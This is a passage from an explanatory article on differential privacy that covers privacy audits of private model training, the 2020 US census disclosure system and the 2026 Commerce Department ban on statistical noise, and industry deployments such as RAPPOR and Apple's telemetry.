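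The auditors mislabelled an image of a digit and drew a checkerboard pattern in its corner. They then trained 100,000 models with this image and 100,000 without it. A rule based on each model's loss correctly identified 4,922 models in the first group and wrongly flagged 174 in the second. If the claimed privacy guarantee held, a rule that wrongly flagged 174 models should correctly identify only about 216. The results put ε above 2.79, using a method that would overstate this lower bound less than once in ten billion audits.

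The mistake was that the program divided each example's error signal by the batch size before clipping it, but computed the noise as if the division came afterwards. With batches of 4,096 examples, this made the noise 4,096 times too small. The designers accepted the finding and began increasing the noise, which reduces accuracy considerably. The auditors knew of two earlier programs with very similar errors. They used over 250,000 models, but estimated that 1,000, which would take about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the privacy claim with 99% confidence.

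Nasr and colleagues tested their 2023 method on errors that they had planted in working code, each time with a claimed ε of 1.27. When the program clipped the average gradient instead of each example's gradient, they measured an ε above 35, while older audits found a violation but gave figures below 10. The new method also caught a program that drew its noise from only 100 possible random seeds, which two of the older methods missed. A similar error has occurred in real code, when an official example for JAX, Google's numerical software, reused a random seed. The new method detected noise that was slightly too weak when the true ε was 1.57, but the older audits still missed this error when the true ε was 2.17.

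These tests put the canary in every step, so they would probably miss errors in how a program chooses its batches. For example, a program that shuffles its data but reports the guarantee for Poisson sampling could pass.

*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) extends this kind of testing to whole software libraries. Its audit records the inputs to each noise-adding component, runs that component repeatedly on the same inputs and estimates its distribution of privacy losses. A privacy accountant then combines these estimates into a figure for the whole program. The auditor does not have to repeat the computationally intensive preparation of the data or trust the program's own accounting. The result applies only to the datasets and the path through the program that the auditor tested.

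### Auditing with one training run

Training a large model even twice may be too expensive. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, instead put many canaries in the same run. They flip a coin to decide whether to include each canary, train one model, and score how well the model fits each canary. They guess that the highest-scoring canaries were in the data and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and make no guess about the rest.

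If the training is ε-private with δ = 0, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1), which is 98% at ε = 4. If 800 of 1,000 guesses are right, the 80% rate corresponds to ε = ln 4, or about 1.4. Allowing for chance at 95% confidence lowers this to roughly 1.2.

Earlier researchers had also attacked several canaries in one model, but they had not proved that they could treat the guesses as separate trials. The rule for groups does not help, because it multiplies ε by the number of canaries. Steinke and colleagues proved that if δ is small, one run with many canaries is essentially as good as many runs with one canary each, because the coin flips are independent. On CIFAR-10, with access to every training step, they measured a lower bound of 1.8 on ε, where the proven upper bound was 4. The canaries lowered the model's accuracy by less than 5%.

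Part of the remaining gap comes from reducing each canary's score to a guess of "in" or "out". Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) use the scores themselves in *Let's Ask Gauss*. When the auditor sees every training step, the normalised sum of these scores approximately follows a bell curve, whose shape gives a tighter bound than the guesses do. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) covers the harder case where the auditor may only insert records and examine the finished model.

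Auditors with access only to the finished model have also come closer to the proven value by using several training runs. In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) chose the network's starting parameters to make the canary as visible as possible, which the proofs allow. At a proven ε of 10, they measured 6.48 on the full MNIST dataset and 4.96 on the full CIFAR-10 dataset. With only 1,000 training records, they measured 7.21 and 6.95.

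### Why a failed attack proves little

An audit can refute a claimed ε but cannot prove it. A claim of differential privacy covers every record, so a single canary that breaks the limit refutes the claim, however artificial the canary is. The only remaining doubt is statistical, and the auditor can reduce it by training more models.

If the measured ε stays below the claimed ε, the training may be private, or the auditor may have chosen the wrong canary or dataset, used a weak attack, or trained too few models. Tramèr and colleagues tried 25 digits before choosing the one for their main audit, and they point out that failing to find a violation with that digit would not have confirmed the guarantee for the others. Rare privacy failures are even harder to find. A program that prints a patient's file once in a million runs would almost certainly pass an audit of 1,000 runs. For the same reason,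 finding that VaultGemma reproduced none of its sampled training text did not establish its ε.

The proof covers every record and every attack, but only if the program implements the algorithm correctly. Backpropagation Clipping had a privacy analysis, but its program added the wrong amount of noise. An audit can catch such errors because it tests the program itself, but it cannot rule out a better attack. Jagielski and colleagues compare audits to cryptanalysis, the practice of trying to break ciphers, which informs cipher design without replacing it.

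### The dispute over realistic attackers

Models trained with a large ε often resist every attack that a realistic outsider could carry out. Some researchers and companies conclude that they can safely use a large ε, which reduces accuracy less than a small one. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued, with some experimental evidence, that language models trained at ε = 100,000 might be safe in practice, although the theorem guarantees practically no privacy at that value.

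There are reasonable grounds for this view. Most companies never publish the intermediate models, and outsiders cannot insert gradients into their training. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues limited the attacker to inserting one image and examining the finished model, and measured an ε of about 1.6 on CIFAR-10, compared with a proven 8. On images of random pixels with random labels, they could not show any leakage. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) expresses the hope that current accounting considerably overestimates the true ε, but also reports that audits come within about 30% of the proven value under a broad range of assumptions about the attacker.

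The opposing view is that a low measurement may only reflect a weak attack. In 2021, an attacker who could only query the finished CIFAR-10 model reached about 8% of the proven ε. In 2023, an attacker who could also choose the inserted image reached 20%, and in 2024, one who could also choose the starting parameters reached 50%. These figures are not directly comparable, because the attackers, networks and values of ε differed. Still, an organisation that publishes a model today cannot recall it when someone finds a better attack. A hospital that trains its own network from secret random parameters has some extra protection against the 2024 attack, though no theorem quantifies it. If the hospital fine-tunes a downloaded model instead, someone else chose the starting parameters and anyone can read them.

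Some real attackers have the stronger powers. In federated learning, many phones or hospitals train a model together by exchanging updates, so a dishonest participant can see the intermediate models and submit a gradient it designed. Nasr and colleagues therefore rejected the general claim that a large ε is harmless in practice, while accepting that attackers with fewer powers currently do much worse than the theorem allows. A trainer could reasonably rely on this gap if no outsider can see or influence the training. But the protection then depends on keeping training closed, and the trainer should say so instead of presenting the measured ε as a guarantee.

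Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026), in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, make a related objection to DP-SGD. It protects the training data even from someone who holds the model's parameters, but users of a commercial chatbot usually see only its answers. They argue that the provider sacrifices accuracy and uses extra computing to defend against access it never grants. Private prediction instead adds the noise to the answers, but every answer then uses up some of the privacy budget, and a language model's answer consists of hundreds of tokens. With DP-SGD, answers use no more of the budget because they are post-processing.

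One system divides the private text into 128 overlapping subsets, with every record in exactly half of them, and trains a small add-on to a public model for each subset. It picks one subset at random as the "real" one and keeps the choice secret. The add-ons vote on each token, and the system adds noise in proportion to their disagreement, so it adds none when they all agree. In a test with the smallest GPT-2, the system kept 74% of the benefit of fine-tuning. After a million tokens, an attacker could guess whether a record was in the real subset with at most 51.08% accuracy.

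This guarantee depends on assumptions that DP-SGD does not need. It relies on the random choice of subset, whereas differential privacy covers every pair of neighbouring datasets. It also does not protect against someone who steals the parameters, so it would be no use for a model such as VaultGemma, whose parameters anyone can download.

It may also fail to protect the text itself. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani forced some of the add-ons to memorise a canary. In one test, attackers could not detectably beat chance at guessing whether the canary was in the real subset. The system still printed the canary, about equally often whether or not the real add-on had memorised it, because the canary was in the private text either way. Differential privacy with a small ε would compare that system with one whose private text had never contained the canary, and which would almost never print it.

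## The 2020 United States census and the 2026 ban on statistical noise

The US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy after its own staff reconstructed individual records from published 2010 census tables and found the result alarming. In December 2018 it announced that it would use the method for the 2020 census. In June 2026 its parent, the Department of Commerce, prohibited the method in new statistics.

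### A legal duty and three censuses of swapping

Until the middle of the nineteenth century, US marshals posted each household's census entry in the town square. Congress first protected individual answers in 1879. Today Title 13 of the US Code forbids the Census Bureau to publish anything that would let a reader identify a particular person's or business's data, and employees who break the rule face fines and prison. The statute doesn't specify how much an attacker might know or how confident an identification must be.

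The Bureau must also publish detailed statistics. Under a 1975 law, it gives the states population counts for drawing election districts, down to the census block, which had an average of 29 residents in 2010. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (Abowd and Hawes, 2022) estimates that the 2010 census produced about 150 billion statistics, nearly 500 for every resident. John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, led its move to differential privacy, so he is also defending that move in the paper.

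In 1970 the Bureau protected small groups by suppression, withholding figures such as tables for areas with fewer than five households. Users disliked the gaps, and the Bureau came to think that the remaining figures still revealed too much. From 1990 it instead used swapping, in which a program exchanged the records of some households with those of similar households nearby. In 2000 and 2010 the program favoured households that stood out on their block, and it swapped only households with the same number of people and the same number of adults. A block's total and adult populations therefore stayed exact, but its figures on race and age could be wrong. The Bureau kept the details of the swapping secret because publishing them would have helped attackers undo it, so researchers couldn't correct for the errors.

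In the samples of individual records that it gave researchers, the Bureau named an area only if at least 100,000 people lived there, but for tables it considered swapping enough protection even on a block with a single resident. Abowd and Hawes trace this difference to an old assumption that tables are inherently safer than records, which Dinur and Nissim's proof had contradicted in 2003.

The Bureau had already used differential privacy in 2008 for OnTheMap, a product that shows where people live and work, but that was a much smaller undertaking than a census.

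### Rebuilding the 2010 records

Each published count gives an equation that the unknown records must satisfy. Suppose a block has two residents. One table shows a man aged 30 to 34 and a woman aged 60 or 61, and another shows one white and one Asian resident. Two sets of records fit these tables. If a third table shows a white woman, only one set fits. Commercial software can now solve such systems of equations for the whole country.

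The Bureau's team used a small part of the 2010 tables to rebuild a record for every resident, with block, sex, age, race and Hispanic ethnicity. Abowd and Hawes report that 91.8% of these records agreed with the confidential originals on all five items. Agreement was 74.0% on blocks with one to nine residents, where the swapping had been heaviest, and 93.0% on blocks with 10 to 49 residents. Ages from 22 upwards counted as agreeing if they fell in the same band of two to five years, with everyone over 84 in one band.

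These records had no names, so the team matched them by block, sex and age to a file that did, and attached the reconstructed race and ethnicity to the person it found. An attacker could do the same with a commercial database. *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (Muralidhar, 2022) summarises the Bureau's claim as being that an attacker with an accurate outside file could reidentify 179 million people, about 58% of the population.

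Krishnamurty Muralidhar, a business professor at the University of Oklahoma, rejects the claim, arguing that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the published tables and that each gives different identities to the people in them. An attacker who finds one reconstruction therefore doesn't know whether it is the right one. Without the third table, an attacker reconstructing the two-person block would have to choose between two answers. The objection is weaker wherever the tables overlap enough to leave a single answer.

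*Escalation of Commitment* (2024), a later critique, argues that on most blocks anyone can rebuild the records with simple arithmetic from a handful of tables, which already break down each block by sex and age group for separate racial groups. It also suggests that the Bureau switched from single years of age to age bands because it found single years hard to recover, and it criticises the Bureau's matching of records to names as largely random. These are reasonable complaints about how the Bureau dramatised its experiment. But if simple arithmetic turns the tables into records, the tables were never much safer than the records, which was the Bureau's main point.

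In 2022, the demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper asked how many matches chance alone would produce, a baseline needed to interpret the Bureau's match rate. Roughly 0.65% of Americans are women aged 30, for example, so an invented record of a 30-year-old woman has about a 48% chance of matching the age and sex of someone in a block of 100 people. Ruggles and Van Riper simulated guesses of this kind and concluded that chance could explain most of the Bureau's matches.

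*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023) replied that the two demographers had reached a spurious match rate by leaving out a condition that the Bureau's own matching enforced. Its better reply was that the attack's high precision on the people the Bureau considered most vulnerable was due entirely to the presence of their data in the published tables. For example, if a woman's race differs from that of everyone else on her block, an attacker who guesses the most common race will be wrong only about her. If he gets her race right from the tables, he has learned it from her own answer. An average over the population hides this difference, because guessing the most common race and reconstructing the data give the same answer for most people.

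The published evidence supports a narrower claim than the headline figure of 179 million. The 2010 tables revealed many individual answers, most of them harmless, and exposed people with unusual characteristics the most. Whether that broke the law depends on the meaning of "can be identified", which Title 13 does not define.

The harm is easier to see with data from two years. Desfontaines points out that an attacker could rebuild the records from two successive releases and look for people whose reported sex changed.

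### How TopDown produced the 2020 tables

The system that replaced swapping was called the TopDown algorithm. Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022), in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm*, describe the version that produced the redistricting data, the first detailed release of the 2020 census. It worked in five steps:

1. The program counted residents in every combination of the recorded characteristics, such as race, ethnicity and whether the person was of voting age. It did this separately for the nation and for each state, county, tract, block group and block.
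2. It added random whole numbers, drawn from a version of the Gaussian distribution, to the counts at every level.
3. For the nation, it looked for the set of non-negative whole numbers that came closest to the noisy counts.
4. It divided the national numbers among the states, again staying close to the noisy counts but making each state's total population exactly equal to the real one. It then divided each state among its counties, and so on down to the blocks.
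5. It wrote out an artificial record for every person in the final counts, and the Bureau's usual software made the tables from those records.

Working from the top down keeps the errors in large areas small. Suppose a county has 10,000 blocks and the noise on each has a standard deviation of 5. If the Bureau added up the noisy blocks, the noise in the county's total would have a standard deviation of 500. If it counts the county directly and adds noise once, the standard deviation is 5. But each resident is then in six counts instead of one, so the privacy loss must cover all six.

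The requirement that published numbers be plausible introduced a bias. Suppose the program has already fixed the population of a block group at 60. Its three blocks actually have 50, 10 and 0 residents, and the third contains only vacant holiday homes. The noisy counts come out at 48, 13 and −4. No block can have −4 residents, so the program raises the third count to zero, takes one person from the second, and might publish 48, 12 and 0. In another run, the third block's noisy count might be 4, and its published count might stay above zero. An empty block can gain people from the noise but never lose any, and since the total is fixed, the populated blocks must on average lose people.

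Post-processing cannot weaken the guarantee, but steps 3 to 5 are not pure post-processing, because the program also used exact figures from the confidential data. Most importantly, it used the state totals, which decide how many seats each state gets in Congress. Abowd and colleagues call such figures invariants and leave them out of the privacy accounting. Someone who knew every other resident of Wyoming could use the exact total to tell whether a particular woman had been counted there. The definition is supposed to cover even such a far-fetched attacker. Abowd and colleagues leave open how the invariants change the meaning of the guarantee. Cohen, Duchin and colleagues (2022), in *Census TopDown*, call the system's overall privacy guarantees poorly understood.

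### What an epsilon of 19.61 allows

Accounts of the 2020 census usually quote a total ε of 19.61 for the redistricting data, which gives a factor e^19.61 of about 330 million. On its own, this bound excludes almost nothing, since an attacker who initially gave some fact about a resident a one-in-a-million chance of being true could become 99.7% sure of it without violating the bound.

The Bureau's staff did their accounting in another quantity, ρ, which adds up over releases. For Gaussian noise it equals Δ²/(2σ²), the average privacy loss from the earlier discussion of composition. The final setting was ρ = 2.63. A standard conversion is

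ε = ρ + 2√(ρ·ln(1/δ)),

which gives about 18.2 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ and about 13.6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Other ways of converting and adding up give other values, so one ε is a poor summary of the same noise, as Abowd and colleagues themselves warn.

A ratio of 330 million almost never occurs. With Gaussian noise at ρ = 2.63, the typical ratio of probabilities is about e^2.63, or 14, even for the worst pair of datasets. Suppose an attacker knows everybody else's answers and has narrowed one resident's record down to two equally likely versions. By the formula for two overlapping bell curves, he has at most an 87% chance of picking the right one. This guarantee is weak, but it holds even against a very strong attacker. If the two versions differed only in race, he would find them harder to tell apart, because some of the counts would be the same for both.

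The privacy guarantee is weaker for families because the unit of privacy is a person. For a group of k people whose records all change in the same way, ρ grows with k². Five adults of the same race in one home can have a ρ of about 66, which is too high for the theorem to protect what they have in common. The Bureau also used additional privacy budget for the more detailed tables it published later.

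The Bureau's Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee, a group of senior officials, set the total ε and divided it among the questions. Abowd and colleagues write that the committee generally fixed the accuracy that users needed and asked for the smallest privacy loss that would deliver it, whereas in textbooks an organisation picks ε first and then gets as much accuracy as it can. Desfontaines writes in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that the Bureau chose differential privacy because it preserved the most useful data of the options that stopped the reconstruction attack, not because its mathematics was elegant. The resulting ε was much larger than theorists would recommend.

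### Was the published data accurate enough?

Alarm began before the release, when the Bureau ran trial versions of TopDown on the 2010 data so that users could compare the results with known figures. In *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting*, Kenny and colleagues (2021) used such trial data to simulate thousands of possible election maps. A state must draw its congressional districts with almost equal populations, and the courts treat the census count as the true one. The study found that districts drawn to be equal on the noisy data would be unequal on the original data. It also found that TopDown tended to undercount racially or politically mixed precincts, which could mislead a court examining a map for discrimination.

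They also objected on privacy grounds that they could predict registered voters' race from names and addresses about as well with the protected data as with the original data. Supporters of differential privacy don't count this as a failure, because a neighbourhood's racial make-up is a general fact that the definition lets anyone learn, like the link between smoking and cancer. Still, a resident who expected the system to hide her race could reasonably feel misled.

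The Bureau responded by using less noise. In June 2021, after the trial that Kenny and colleagues examined, it set final parameters that allowed a larger privacy loss than the trial had. *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection* (2023), by some of the same researchers, found TopDown and the old swapping method about equally accurate. Both methods' errors were mostly no larger than the census's other errors but could be substantial in places with few people. Swapping had also introduced errors, but no one outside the Bureau could measure their size.

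Cory McCartan, one of those researchers and now a statistician at Penn State, still thinks the block-level errors matter. He told The Center Square, a news service, that drawing districts from block-level racial data can magnify these errors, though other census errors remain larger at the level of whole districts. Ruggles told the same outlet that the Bureau had added so little noise that the 2020 data were "virtually unaffected". He meant this as criticism, since he thinks the privacy threat was "laughably exaggerated". His remark also fits the formal analysis, in which a very large ε adds little error but also guarantees little privacy.

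Census counts also affect how funding is distributed. In *Policy Impacts of Statistical Uncertainty and Privacy*, Steed found that noise added for privacy would misdirect only a little more funding than existing errors in the data already do. Both kinds of error could disadvantage marginalised groups, and he found that changes to the funding rules could reduce the harm from either.

The widest test came in October 2026. In a study for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Ryan Steed, Eduardo Abraham Schnadower Mustri and Alessandro Acquisti examined 303 findings from 93 published social science papers. According to MIT Sloan's *New research finds privacy protections preserve most social science findings*, about 91% of the conclusions held at commonly used settings of differential privacy, and 77% at much stricter ones. The effects of differential privacy were generally smaller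 than the differences seen in many replication studies.

The result is evidence against the claim that noise ruins research, but it doesn't resolve the complaint of a mapmaker or a village mayor. Social scientists usually estimate patterns across thousands of people, where the noise averages out, but a mayor needs a single number, and the error in that number remains.

### The lawsuits in Alabama and Florida

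Republican officials in Alabama sued in 2021 to stop the Bureau from using the new system for redistricting data. They eventually dropped the case, and states across the country drew their maps from the noisy figures.

America First Legal filed a second suit four years later, in September 2025, in federal court in Tampa. Stephen Miller, now a deputy chief of staff to President Trump, co-founded the law group. The group claimed that differential privacy and group quarters imputation had deprived Florida of two seats in Congress. The Bureau uses group quarters imputation to estimate the number of residents in places such as nursing homes and student halls that failed to report.

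The claim about differential privacy could not have been right, because seats depend only on state populations, which the Bureau had published exactly. The claim about imputation was also weak. McCartan, who analysed the data for the groups opposing the suit, found that imputation had added 16,500 people to Florida's count and that removing imputed people from every state's count would not have moved any seats. America First Legal and its allies also argued that the noise favoured Democratic cities over the countryside. According to The Center Square, an analysis by the National Conference of State Legislatures found that the noise tends to raise rural counts and lower urban ones, as one would expect if it can add residents to sparse places more easily than it can remove them.

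Three judges dismissed the suit in February 2026 because the plaintiffs had waited too long. The plaintiffs refiled, dropping the challenge to differential privacy and keeping the one to imputation. By June the court had not ruled on requests to dismiss the new version. Opponents of differential privacy had failed twice in court when the Department of Commerce gave them more than they had asked for.

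### Order 216-26

The Department of Commerce's order *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) took effect on 4 June 2026. It covers all official statistics that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which produces the national income figures, publish. It defines noise infusion as protecting a dataset "by adding random values, or noise, to certain entries". Its main rule reads, "Any use of noise infusion is inconsistent with the Department's policies."

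Of the two remaining methods, the bureaus should normally use coarsening, which includes rounding, merging groups and publishing ranges. They may suppress figures only as a last resort, if the law prohibits coarsening or coarsening would make the statistics useless. Under the order, the Department's primary objective is to provide "accurate and objective information". The order contains no evidence that the existing statistics were inaccurate, does not estimate the risk from the remaining methods, and does not name differential privacy. A final clause preserves all existing legal duties, so Title 13 still applies in full.

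The ban goes well beyond differential privacy. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* explains that noise infusion includes record swapping and synthetic data (artificial records that a model generates to resemble real ones). The Bureau therefore can't go back to the method it used in 2010. It has to return to the kinds of protection it gave up after 1980, although attackers now have far more computing power and outside data. Statistics already published, including the 2020 census, stay as they are. Outside researchers who use confidential data in secure centres may still add noise to their own results.

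MTPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* reports that Kristen Eichamer, a Commerce Department spokesperson, told NPR that the "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the Department's statistics, but gave no examples when asked. The strongest case for the order rests on trust. Most people can understand a table that groups ages into ranges, but few can understand one that contains invented residents. Readers of the grouped table know that its figures are correct, though less detailed, whereas a block published with 12 residents may really have 10. *What's the noise?*, from the Washington research institute Brookings, reports that supporters find the older methods more transparent and easier to understand.

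They are half right about transparency. The Bureau published the algorithm and the noise settings for 2020, so a statistician can work out how wrong a figure is likely to be, which was impossible with swapping. But this openness may have hurt the Bureau. Desfontaines argues that the new data angered users partly because they could no longer ignore the inaccuracies.

Approval of the ban came largely from within the government. In an article, the Census Bureau called it "a positive shift". The groups that had campaigned against differential privacy made their case before June. One was the Center for Renewing America, founded by Russell Vought, who now directs the White House budget office. In April Benjamin Osborne, a legal fellow at the center, accused the government of replacing real communities with "statistical fiction". Ruggles, the most prominent academic critic, had argued that swapping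 had protected the old data well enough, but the order also bans swapping.

### The objections

In July, Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, published the best-known protest, *An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026), with many leading researchers as co-signers. She calls the order a political decision without scientific merit and says that the Department skipped legally required procedures. She cites the Center for Renewing America's own explanation that it opposes differential privacy because, even if the census asked about citizenship, the method would make it impossible to determine any individual's status. Dwork replies that Title 13 requires this protection.

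Her technical argument is that coarsening can leave published figures useless and still give away secrets. One of her examples concerns a county with two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company. Publishing any single company's staff numbers would break the law, so the Bureau publishes only combined figures. With invented numbers, they might look like this:

| | Brewing | Bottling | Published total |
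|---|---|---|---|
| North Bend | 12 (secret) | 5 (secret) | 17 |
| South Bend | 8 (secret) | 10 (secret) | 18 |
| Published total | 20 | 15 | |

Every published number combines two companies. But the owner of the North Bend brewery knows that he employs 12 people. He subtracts 12 from North Bend's total of 17 to find that his neighbour employs 5, and from brewing's total of 20 to find that his competitor employs 8. He then subtracts 8 from South Bend's total of 18 to find that the last company employs 10. Someone who owns none of the companies needs one more total. If the Bureau also publishes the combined staff of the two publicly owned companies, the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler, that total is 22. The other two must then employ 35 − 22 = 13 people. Adding the totals for North Bend and brewing gives 37, which counts the North Bend brewery twice and those other two companies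 once. So the brewery employs (37 − 13)/2 = 12, and the other three numbers can be found by subtraction as before.

An official could notice this problem and withhold a total. Checking every combination of billions of overlapping figures is much harder, and as with the two hospitals' tables, nobody can add up the risk from later releases.

Dwork overstates her case when she describes differential privacy as the best known way to get the most useful data for any given level of privacy, because the comparison only works if both sides measure privacy by the same definition. Critics such as Muralidhar and Ruggles do not accept her definition. If a reconstructed record harms nobody without a confirmed name, then swapping protected people well enough, and the noise made the data less accurate for no benefit. That argument supports choosing the old methods over TopDown, but not the Department's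 order, which forbids both.

Other objections concern the way the Department made the decision. At a statistics conference in August, Steve MacFeely, chief statistician of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, said that professionals normally make such choices and asked Bureau officials how worried they were that people would see political interference. According to the news site Talking Points Memo, the officials replied that many technical standards come from the White House, and denied any political aim. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked federal agencies whether they had enough evidence for the change and had consulted enough experts.

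At that conference the officials conceded that the Bureau would stop publishing some datasets. One of them observed that small populations have always been the hardest to protect and that disclosure avoidance hurts them most. Noise also affects small populations most, but under the order their counts may be withheld instead of distorted. Beth Jarosz of Georgetown University told NPR that the Bureau might be unable to publish data for counties with only a few hundred residents.

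### The American Community Survey and the 2030 census

The first visible effects were on the American Community Survey, which asks a sample of residents each year about income, commuting, education and other topics. Officials use it to distribute federal money. Its tables combine answers to many questions for small areas, and the computer scientist Salil Vadhan, who advised the Bureau on differential privacy, expects protecting them without noise to require very aggressive coarsening.

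In August the Bureau postponed the 2025 results while it adapted to the order. More than 100 organisations complained to the Commerce Secretary about the wait. TPM reported in November that the first results had appeared at the end of October, about six weeks late. The Bureau's calendar gave no date for the next batch, which is normally due in December. Donna Daily, the long-time head of the survey, left on 13 November. People who spoke to TPM anonymously disagreed about why, and some said that she had clashed with political appointees over the order. Staff cuts may also have contributed to the delay, since one report estimated that the Bureau had lost 15% of its workforce by the end of 2025.

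The Bureau doesn't expect the survey to comply fully until 2029. In the meantime, officials may keep using internal files that already contain noise, as long as they add none to new products. Some statistics based on state unemployment insurance records will also keep their noise for now, because the states require it in their agreements with the Bureau. The order also rules out synthetic data in official products, which might please Ruggles. He warned in 2025 that the Bureau's efforts to replace the survey with fully synthetic data threatened its quality more than differential privacy did.

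For the 2030 census, the Department overruled a choice the Bureau's own experts had made. In 2025 a working group compared ten methods, including suppression, rounding, three kinds of swapping and synthetic data, against seven criteria, such as transparency and the ability to track risk over time. The group agreed that noise with a formal guarantee was the best way to protect the total population of each block, and the policy committee accepted this. The Census Bureau's *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program* now carries a notice that it is no longer current. The Bureau plans to publish a trial product in mid-2027 for users to comment on, and its earlier timetable called for all major decisions by the end of a rehearsal in 2028.

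Abowd told NPR that the Bureau will have to redesign the 2030 redistricting data completely, and that he expects most mapmakers to find heavily coarsened figures unusable. Coarsening block populations is awkward because states build districts by adding blocks together until the totals are equal. If the Bureau rounded each block's count to the nearest ten, the rounding error would have a standard deviation of about 2.9 people per block, and about 200 people for a district of 5,000 blocks. Publishing exact totals only for larger areas would prevent mapmakers from splitting those areas.

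The Bureau may also collect less data. TPM's *The Census Bureau’s Eyebrow-Raising Justification for Sweeping 2030 Changes* describes draft final rules from late 2026 under which the 2030 census would no longer ask about race or ethnicity and would leave out most noncitizens. In the drafts, officials defend removing the race question partly by arguing that the government might use the answers against a minority, and they mention the internment of Japanese Americans. A reconstruction attack could not recover answers that the Bureau never collected. Critics reply that courts would also lose the data they need to find racial discrimination in election maps.

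The order is a departmental policy, so a new administration could revoke it after taking office in January 2029. By then the Bureau is supposed to have finished designing the system for the 2030 census.

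## What companies and agencies deployed, and how they chose epsilon

The Census Bureau held everybody's answers and added noise before publishing. Several of the first companies to use differential privacy chose not to collect raw data. Each user's device randomised its data before sending it, as respondents do in a randomised-response survey. Researchers call this the local model, and the arrangement with a trusted data holder the central model. The local model is much less accurate, because every report carries its own noise. If a million people answer a yes-or-no question by the two-coin method, the noise gives the estimated number of true "yes" answers a standard deviation of about 870. A trusted server could publish the same count at the same ε, ln 3, with a standard deviation of about 1.3. The local model therefore suits organisations with millions of users.

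### Statistics from browsers, phones and PCs

Google wanted to know how often malicious software had changed Chrome users' homepages or search engines, without collecting the settings themselves. Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova (2014), in *RAPPOR*, describe the system that Google tried out on users who had agreed to send statistics. It works in four steps:

1. The browser converts a setting, such as a homepage address, into a row of bits. A few fixed formulas each pick a position, and the browser writes 1 there and 0 everywhere else.
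2. It randomises every bit once and stores the result. In the paper's illustration, a bit keeps its value with probability 1/2 and otherwise takes the result of a coin toss, so the stored bit is right three times in four.
3. For each report, it randomises the stored bits again. A stored 1 is sent as 1 with probability 3/4, and a stored 0 is sent as 1 with probability 1/2.
4. Google's server counts the 1s at each position over all reports and works out which candidate addresses would best explain the counts.

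The browser stores its noisy answer because fresh noise in each report would average out. Suppose a woman answers the drug survey every day, with new coin tosses each time. Each "yes" triples the odds that she is a user, and each "no" divides them by three. After 75 "yes" answers and 25 "no" answers, the odds have grown by a factor of 3⁵⁰, which leaves almost no doubt that she is a user. Because the browser reuses its stored answer, an attacker who averages thousands of reports recovers only that noisy answer. The second round of noise, added to each report, stops anyone from using the stored bits as a serial number to track the browser.

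The illustration uses four formulas, so the rows for two different addresses differ in at most eight bits. Each differing bit changes the probability of the stored row by a factor of at most 3, which gives ε = 8 ln 3, or about 8.8, for any number of reports. Google may have used different settings in Chrome. The guarantee weakens if the true value keeps changing in a predictable way, and Erlingsson and colleagues give the extreme example of users who report their age in days every day.

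Apple announced in June 2016 that it would use the local model, but it did not say what ε it had chosen. In *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017) found the values by decompiling the code, changing its configuration files and watching which reports the computer prepared for Apple. Each item had an ε of 1 or 2, which is normal in the research literature. But the settings allowed two new words a day at ε = 2 each, and ten app links, one emoji and one search hint at ε = 1 each, for a total of up to 16 a day across the four features that Apple had first announced.

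The allowance also renewed every day, so over 30 days the daily losses add up to an ε of 480. Advanced composition helps little when the individual releases have an ε of 1 or 2. Tang and colleagues praised Apple for deploying the method at all, but asked it to publish its choices, let users adjust them and cap the total privacy loss over a device's lifetime.

Apple argues that it removes identifiers from the reports, so an insider would struggle to collect one person's reports over a month. That is a real obstacle, but the local guarantee doesn't account for it. Apple later published its settings. *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, by the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines, converts them to daily ε totals of 16 for new words, 4 for emoji and 8 for search hints. The daily total for all Apple features with a documented unit is 54. Desfontaines notes that counting the removal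 of identifiers and the shuffling of reports would presumably give a smaller ε against someone who sees only Apple's results.

Microsoft wanted to know how long people use each app, a number that changes daily. Ding, Kulkarni and Yekhanin (2017), in *Collecting Telemetry Data Privately*, point out that existing local methods protected people well during one round of collection, but that this protection weakened quickly over repeated rounds. Their method keeps a formal guarantee however long the collection runs. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Local Differential Privacy Toward Data Statistics and Analysis* (2020), it stores noisy answers, as RAPPOR does, and also rounds each reading, so a small change in someone's habits usually does not require a new random answer. Microsoft deployed the method in a 2017 version of Windows 10 and collected data from millions of devices.

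### Keyboard models and page views

Google also trains the models that suggest the next word on Gboard, its keyboard for Android phones. It uses federated learning, so the typed text stays on the phone and only model updates leave it. Noise added in training protects users from people who see the finished model, but users still have to trust Google to handle the updates properly on its servers. Desfontaines reports values of ε between 0.69 and 10.61, depending on the language, so the bound on the ratio of probabilities ranges from about 2 to about 40,000. Google's more recent models use considerably more noise.

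The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, worked with the company Tumult Labs and used the central model to publish how many people in each country visited each page each day. Exact counts could expose, for example, the only person in a small country who reads about a banned political party.

The values of ε in this table come from Desfontaines's list:

| System | Unit of privacy | ε | Period covered | Who holds the raw data |
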